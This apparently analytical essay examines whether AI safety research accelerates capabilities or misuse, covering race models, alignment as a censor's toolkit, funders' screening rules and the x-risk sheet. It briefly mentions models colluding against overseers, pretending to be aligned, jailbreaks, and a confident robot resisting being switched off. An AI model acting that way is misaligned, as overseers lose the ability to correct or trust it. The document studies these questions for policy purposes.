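*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three laboratories, using illustrative numbers. Safety knowledge builds up with time and research, and a year of this buildup at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. When the laboratories race, they get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research speed would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

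Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk only to 53.6%, partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns. By his formula, five times the computing power produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The 75% figure comes from a scenario, so none of these numbers is a forecast. But they do show that safety research can be well worth doing in a race while achieving much less than slowing down.

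*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms every firm equally, whether it races or waits, so the danger doesn't affect how fast a firm chooses to go. If the model is right, safety research can't make firms more reckless, because fear wasn't holding them back. The same reasoning explains why safety breakthroughs help most when companies have already reached the limit of performance. Risk compensation requires developers who are cautious enough to slow down because of the danger, but competitive enough to speed up once it shrinks.

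*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom. A safety grant could have a similar effect if it lets a company spend more of its own money on faster development.

Nobody has tested these models on a real race to build dangerous AI, and their conclusions change with their assumptions. *Information in risky technology races*, which summarises a related model, warns against relying too strongly on any single model, including its own.

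### Control in the wrong hands

In all the models above, disaster is an accident, but a system can also do great harm while working exactly as its controller intended. For example, a household robot that reliably carries out its owner's wishes will spy on a tenant if the owner wants it to.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider how aligning AGI could make its misuse more likely. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity to pursue its own goals, but aligning it could give the people who control it enough power to dominate everyone else. Someone planning a dictatorship needs a system that will follow the plan through many steps, which a badly misaligned system wouldn't do.

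Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think that reducing the risk of an AI takeover has to increase the risk of misuse, partly because a system could be aligned with everyone's interests instead of its owner's. Alignment also comes in degrees. Enough of it might prevent a takeover without making the system a reliable tool for a tyrant. But a system could also be obedient enough to help with one devastating attack and still not safe enough to rule out a takeover. They also distinguish a system that shares its controllers' current goals from one that keeps following them as they change their minds. A system that adapts in this way is more useful to someone with a long and changing plan. One that only shares its controllers' current goals may be harder to misuse, but it can become misaligned over time.

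Some researchers expect many current alignment techniques to increase the risk of misuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model towards almost any preference, and "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its methods make "pernicious systems" easier to train. How easily someone can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can type a prompt can attempt a jailbreak, but retraining a model requires permission to fine-tune it, and editing its internal representations requires access to its internals. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives everyone all of these options.

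Governments already use such methods for political control. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects examples from each stage of building a chatbot. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data. China's internet regulator reportedly makes them prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, probably because a filter had caught it.

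Private owners can do the same. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot Grok, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of these changes also led it to praise Hitler. A more precise alignment method might have prevented that while making the political steering harder to notice.

The examples are much stronger evidence of censorship than of catastrophe. A chatbot that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre harms its users, but it doesn't put anyone permanently in power. Censors also have other tools; China, for instance, keeps Western chatbots out. Alignment methods probably do more to make control easier and subtler than to make it possible.

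Defences against one kind of misuse can make another kind easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making models robust to malicious prompts, so that a terrorist can't use one to help with a weapon. But Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", because they let people get around censorship as VPNs do. A perfectly robust model would stop both the terrorist and a citizen who wants to read about a censored massacre. Robustness is therefore more valuable where courts, auditors and competitors limit what the developer can do. For this reason, Ball and Hackemann want independent audits, better tests for censorship and a choice of competing models.

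### What happens without the safety work

The argument about reckless developers applies mainly to expensive methods. RLHF was cheap and customers liked the result, so even a company with no interest in safety had good reasons to use it. Researchers can weaken the argument by making an effective method cheaper or easier to install, which also lowers risk in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. But cheap methods also spread to malicious users, so this reply works better for a test that detects deception than for a technique that makes a model obey anyone.

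Expensive methods can still spread if governments require them. A law that makes every company run the same expensive test also removes the advantage a reckless company would gain by skipping it. Critch thought governments could more easily require a method once researchers had published a working version. He used the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on companies to produce or avoid some large effect on society. His example was Twitter's policy on civic integrity, which he saw as partly a response to demands from its own employees. Critch wanted researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions, without exaggerating how complete they are.

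Demonstrating that a safety method works doesn't guarantee strong rules. On 29 September 2026 six large technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limits on speed, so in his model each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before. Auditors can use safety research to decide what to look for, but governments have to decide what happens when a system fails.

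Withholding safety work also does nothing about the systems people already use. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to alignment research, citing reported cases in which missing or faulty alignment contributed to users' suicides. They expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with less supervision. A repressive government can also keep using existing methods after safety researchers stop improving them.

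Withholding a method makes most sense if its absence is the only thing keeping a dangerous system out of use. In the earlier example, withholding made sense if there was less than a one-in-five chance that the company would release its 20%-risk system anyway. If five racing companies decided separately, and each had a 10% chance of releasing such a system without the method, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41%.

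## How funders, laboratories and researchers decide

Funders can rarely estimate how likely a company would be to release a dangerous system if the research they fund were not done. They mostly rely on simpler rules about which projects to accept, and some large funders state no rule about safety research that could also make AI more capable.

### A rule against by-products

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million programme with the philanthropic funders Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. It also supported many of the safety researchers discussed above.

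NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, covered systems that use machine learning, such as driverless cars and medical software. It excluded proposals that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy on standard tasks. Suppose a team wants to give a household robot a larger vision model so that it sees better and breaks fewer glasses. The robot would be safer, but its maker would want the better model anyway. The rule excludes this project without requiring NSF to guess what the maker would do.

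However, the rule concerns only where the safety gain comes from. A project that directly reduces accidents can pass even if it also makes the system much more capable, or gives engineers an insight that is mostly useful for capability. Applicants also didn't have to show that industry would neglect the work. NSF wanted research that developers could use at scale, and would count the programme a success if developers could explain, with rigorous evidence, why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments. A funder worried about risk compensation would count some of that deployment as a harm.

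NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That is odd if the goal was to avoid capability side effects, because Hendrycks and Woodside had named robustness to deliberately misleading inputs as an area with almost no such effects. NSF may have considered this work part of computer security research.

NSF returned proposals unread unless they included four labelled sections covering the system's components, the rationale for its safety, a safety plan and a validation plan. None of these sections had to discuss capability. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could read the anonymous reviews, but NSF alone chose which proposals to fund.

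### What the programme paid for

In its first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million and described 11 projects. One, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, would detect data unlike anything in a system's training data. This is anomaly detection, which Hendrycks and Mazeika use as their standard example of safety work with few side effects.

Several other projects concerned robots and vehicles. Princeton researchers planned a supervisor that would watch a self-driving car or home robot and intervene when necessary. A University of Virginia team would test driverless-car software on rare but realistic scenarios, then improve it so that the failures didn't recur. Both projects satisfy the rule because they target failures directly. But a driverless-car company has strong reasons to do the Virginia team's work itself. The best argument for the grant is that a university will publish methods a company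 might keep secret, and that companies have trouble with rare situations, as Waymo did with construction zones.

A later award funded work on a robot much like the one that throws away letters. It was worth $1,499,417, just under the programme's limit of $1.5 million per project (University of New Hampshire, *SLES* grant record). *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* (Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche, 2025) describes the planned robot, which would help older people stay in their own homes by doing jobs such as clearing the breakfast table and turning off the stove. Caregivers would teach it by demonstration.

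A robot that only imitates caregivers can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones, so it can copy their mistakes. Caregivers also have little time, and even a dozen demonstrations may be too many. Begum and colleagues can find the bad demonstrations, or the bad parts of them, and discard them before training. They can also use the demonstrations to work out a set of states that the robot can always stay within, which lets them guarantee that it reaches the place where it has to work. They can't yet guarantee that its arm will then do the job correctly, such as turning the right knob on a stove.

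The by-product rule is hard to apply to this project because it works best when researchers can measure safety and ordinary performance separately, which is often impossible in robotics. Discarding bad demonstrations should make the robot both safer and better at its job, and when the job is to turn off a stove, success at the task is a large part of safety.

### Choosing by topic

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. It listed 21 areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas for which it would set a high bar. The favourites included research on whether models could collude against their overseers, and on estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests. The three high-bar areas were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches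 to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy said it had favoured areas its evaluators knew well and was not ranking them by objective importance.

The call's overview has no rule about capability side effects, and the eligibility criteria for each area are in a separate guide. The choice of topics limits these side effects to some extent, since few customers would pay for an experiment on whether a model only pretends to be aligned, but it is a crude filter. For example, one of the starred areas, on practical uses of interpretability, includes "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Evaluators need this to find out how dangerous a model is, and a company can use it to get more work out of the same model.

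The danger is greater in Open Philanthropy's parallel call for better capability evaluations, which offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy wanted extremely hard tests of abilities such as AI research, ideally ones that would take world-class experts several days. Governments and companies need such tests to agree on when to slow down. But FrontierMath had already raised the worry that developers could use a hard benchmark to improve their models, and a good test of AI research would be an even more useful target. In the comments on the announcement, one critic objected that evaluations support companies' "safety-washing", and the reply was that AI companies were not the main audience. Neither discussed whether the tests would help those companies build stronger models.

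### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance.

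Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It hoped to encourage alignment research inside OpenAI, make safety work more respectable elsewhere and learn how the field was developing. It also reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations working only to reduce risk. The OpenAI grant was eight times the $3.75 million over three years recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

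Open Philanthropy's published reasons for funding OpenAI don't list faster AI progress as a drawback, although general support could pay for capability research as easily as for safety. This omission may not have changed the decision. OpenAI had other large sources of money, so $10 million a year probably sped it up less than it would have sped up a poorer organisation. For the same reason, the money should also have given Open Philanthropy less influence. A careful assessment would have estimated both effects, preferably with outside help. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, and it planned to review after three years whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk.

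### Funders that ask about side effects or alternatives

The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's team tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of doing serious harm, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. The team worries particularly about work that could significantly speed up AI progress or help someone pass off dangerous AI as safe. It previously recommended AI safety grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for reducing existential risk, and planned to take a similar approach at ARM.

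Fund managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average passes a threshold of around 2.5 to 3. Suppose four managers give a project +4 and a fifth gives it −3 because she thinks it will speed up AI. The average is 2.6, so her objection stops the grant only if the threshold is above 2.6. Averaging handles a danger that only one manager noticed in the same way as an ordinary difference of opinion.

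ARM Fund's *Grants* lists some of the team's earlier grants, including $200,000 to David Krueger's deep learning and alignment group at the University of Cambridge for computing resources. A group can use the same computers for safety or capability research, so funders have to judge the people as well as the proposal. Krueger had at least thought about the problem, since he proposed a systematic study of it in 2019.

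Britain's AISI runs a much larger fund with industry and philanthropic partners. Its page *The Alignment Project* reports more than £27 million in first-round grants to over 60 projects. *How to apply* lists relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver as the five criteria, and states no rule about capability side effects. Applicants don't seem to have asked for one either, since the questions in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) cover matters such as budgets, start dates and permission to publish.

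The project's scope still excludes much ordinary product research. AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks for ways to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and ways to design systems that don't try. But each partner may also score applications by its own criteria. The partners include the charity Schmidt Sciences and several companies that sell AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A company might prefer research it can use in its products.

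The UK government would probably be pleased if its alignment project sped up AI adoption. Its announcement of the project described trust as one of the largest barriers to adoption and said that solving alignment would remove that barrier. Critch feared faster adoption because it leaves less time for treaties.

In a smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, AISI asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This criterion is about counterfactual impact, but applicants can easily interpret it too narrowly. A professor may truthfully say that she can't do the work without a grant, even if a company is about to do the same work with its own money.

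### Questions for researchers

For individual researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote an "x-risk sheet" of 15 questions to answer about each paper. Seven need written answers, and the other eight are boxes to tick. A tick is a warning sign, but not a decisive one.

| | Question, shortened | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How is the work meant to reduce existential risk? | Makes authors state their case and answer objections |
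| 2 | Which dangers does it affect directly? | Identifies specific failures, such as deception or power-seeking |
| 3 | Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Gives credit for things like better audits or cheaper safety features |
| 4 | In what future could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life? | Separates preventing catastrophes from other benefits |
| 5 | Do the results depend on strong assumptions, weak models or delicate settings? | Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI |
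| 6 | Is it implausible that a machine could ever do this much better than people? | If so, human-level AI may make the work obsolete |
| 7 | Does it depend on hand-designed features, expert supervision or reliable people? | People are unreliable, so such methods are too |
| 8 | Does it cost much capability or economic value? | Companies may not use it unless a law requires it |
| 9 | How does it improve safety more than capability? | Asks for the overall balance |
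| 10 | How might it speed up capability or bring existential risks closer? | Makes authors argue against their own work |
| 11 | Does it advance a standard capability task? | Looks for obvious side effects |
| 12 | Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness? | Looks for broader side effects |
| 13 | Do cleverer or better-educated people tend to be better at it? | Suggests whether smarter AI would improve at it too |
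| 14 | Does safety improve along with capability, or because of it? | Looks for by-products |
| 15 | What else is uncertain or needs explaining? | Leaves room for qualifications |

A method that avoids a tick on question 8 tends to get one on question 12, and vice versa. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for adversarial training, which trains an image model on inputs designed to fool it. They ticked question 8, because the method is expensive and makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, but not question 12. RLHF would probably get the opposite answers, since it makes models more helpful and companies are eager to use it. Only a method that is inexpensive, barely reduces performance and adds little to a product would avoid both ticks. A researcher choosing among other methods has to decide which tick is the more serious warning.

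The written answers can reveal side effects that a reader would not find in the abstract. One of the sample sheets covers text games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments faster, the researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently. The sheet states that this helped capability research, but leaves question 12 unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. That reasoning may well be right, but it is also the excuse that Krueger thought researchers found too convenient, and no independent reviewer has to check it.

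Other papers have since used the sheet. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues in its sheet that making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge removes particular capabilities and improves none. *HarmBench* (2024), a test of how well models refuse harmful requests, concedes in its answer to question 10 that automated attack tools could make AI more reliable and so give companies more reason to let it work autonomously. Hendrycks is an author of both papers, however, so they are weak evidence that the sheet has spread beyond his circle. A workshop also offered pr ​izes for filling in the sheet well or for any similar analysis. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety workshop 2022* (2022), half of the workshop's $100,000 in prizes was for papers that adequately explained how they related to existential risk.

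None of the sheet's questions requires a number or directly addresses how many people will use the result. HarmBench brings up deployment unprompted, but less candid researchers could complete the whole sheet without mentioning it.

### Deciding what to publish

Researchers who have made a risky discovery can keep it secret. In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed by default", so results would stay inside the institute unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI thought some of its ideas might advance capability, and that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider publication at every step. But outsiders couldn't check the work or build on it, which made it harder for MIRI to earn the credibility Krueger thought it needed.

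The policy matters less now because MIRI does much less research of that kind. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical alignment work, and it has to make its arguments in public to persuade governments to halt AI development.

In 2023, Anthropic generally withheld capability research but published a good deal of safety research. Such a policy stops deliberate capability advances from spreading, but not unintended ones. For example, the Anthropic findings that helped Fu and colleagues design H3 were interpretability research, which the policy allowed the company to publish.

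Anthropic still publishes many safety results and reveals little about how it trains its models. In 2023, when it was a small company, this secrecy meant giving up some scientific recognition. Now that it is a leading AI company, it has commercial reasons to keep its methods from competitors, so its secrecy is no longer much evidence of concern about acceleration. Withholding papers also slows the field less once a company sells models built on the research, because competitors can see what is possible and try to match it.

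### One proposal under four rules

Suppose a university team asks for $600,000 to help household robots learn preferences from fewer corrections, such as an owner taking a letter out of the robot's gripper. Existing methods need about 40 corrections before a robot reliably leaves personal papers alone, but most owners give up after ten. The team thinks ten could be enough. Companies would be interested in such a method. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes the need for many expert demonstrations as a barrier to using robots in the real world, and offers methods that learn from easier feedback, such as comparisons and ratings.

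Four reviewers each apply a different rule. All the figures below are invented.

| Rule | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude by-products | Fund | Most corrections turn out to concern ordinary mistakes |
| Require a measured gain relative to capability | Fund | The funder insists on no capability gain at all |
| Estimate side effects numerically | Reject for now | Evidence that the method won't transfer to general-purpose AI |
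| Ask about deployment | Fund with conditions | Sales grow more than accidents per robot fall |

The reviewer who excludes by-products looks at what the owners are correcting. If most corrections stop the robot from touching private or dangerous things, the project improves safety directly and passes. If most tell it which cupboard the plates go in, the project is about tidying, and any safety benefit is a by-product. The reviewer asks for a breakdown of past corrections and finds that 70% concern privacy or danger, so the project passes. She might well reject it if she asked, as AISI's Challenge Fund does, whether a robot company would do the same research next year.

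The reviewer who wants a measured gain asks for a pilot experiment. After ten corrections each, robots using the old method finish 80% of their tasks and do something harmful 20 times per 1,000 tasks. Robots using the new method finish 84% and do something harmful eight times per 1,000. Other robots that finish 84% of their tasks average 17 harmful actions per 1,000, so greater competence would explain only three of the 12 harmful actions that the new method prevents. The project passes, although Hendrycks and Woodside's stricter policy would count the rise of four percentage points in finished tasks against it.

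The numerical estimate has to measure progress across the whole field. If the project advances robot preference learning by six months, and this area makes up 0.5% of the research needed for existential safety, the benefit is about 0.9 days of safety research. Christiano guessed that it takes ten days of safety research to offset the harm from one day of capability progress. At that ratio, the project breaks even if it brings dangerous AI forward by about two hours.

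Selling a few more household robots might stay within that limit. But learning from less feedback would also be useful for language models, and RLHF has already spread from simulated robots to chatbots. A 1% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by a month is an expected advance of 0.3 days, more than three times the limit. This reviewer rejects the proposal unless the team can show that the chance of such a transfer is below about 0.3%. Nobody can reliably measure a probability that small, and someone who thought the area ten times as important for existential safety would accept a 3% chance. Still, the calculation draws attention to the possible transfer to language models, which the other reviewers missed. The team could begin to test for it by trying the method on a small language model.

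The reviewer who asks about deployment starts from the pilot's finding that each robot does 60% less harm. Total harm therefore falls unless robots do more than 2.5 times as much work in homes. If easier teaching triples their use, total harm rises by 20%, although some of those robots may replace people who also make mistakes. The reviewer agrees to fund the project if a manufacturer shares its accident records and the team doesn't adapt the method for robots that build other robots, where faster adoption could matter far more.

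The reviewers reach different verdicts because the pilot shows what happens to one robot, while the objections concern general-purpose AI and the number of robots in use, questions that no experiment on a single robot can settle. A funder could reasonably combine the rules by using the by-product test as a quick first screen, requiring a pilot from the proposals that pass, and making the harder estimates only for methods that might transfer or spread quickly.

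Even then, the team should check whether a robot that is 99% sure of its owner's wishes is right 99% of the time, especially in homes unlike the ones where it learned. None of the four rules requires this test, but a robot that learns from ten corrections instead of 40 becomes confident on less evidence, and in the off-switch game a confident robot has less incentive to let people switch it off.
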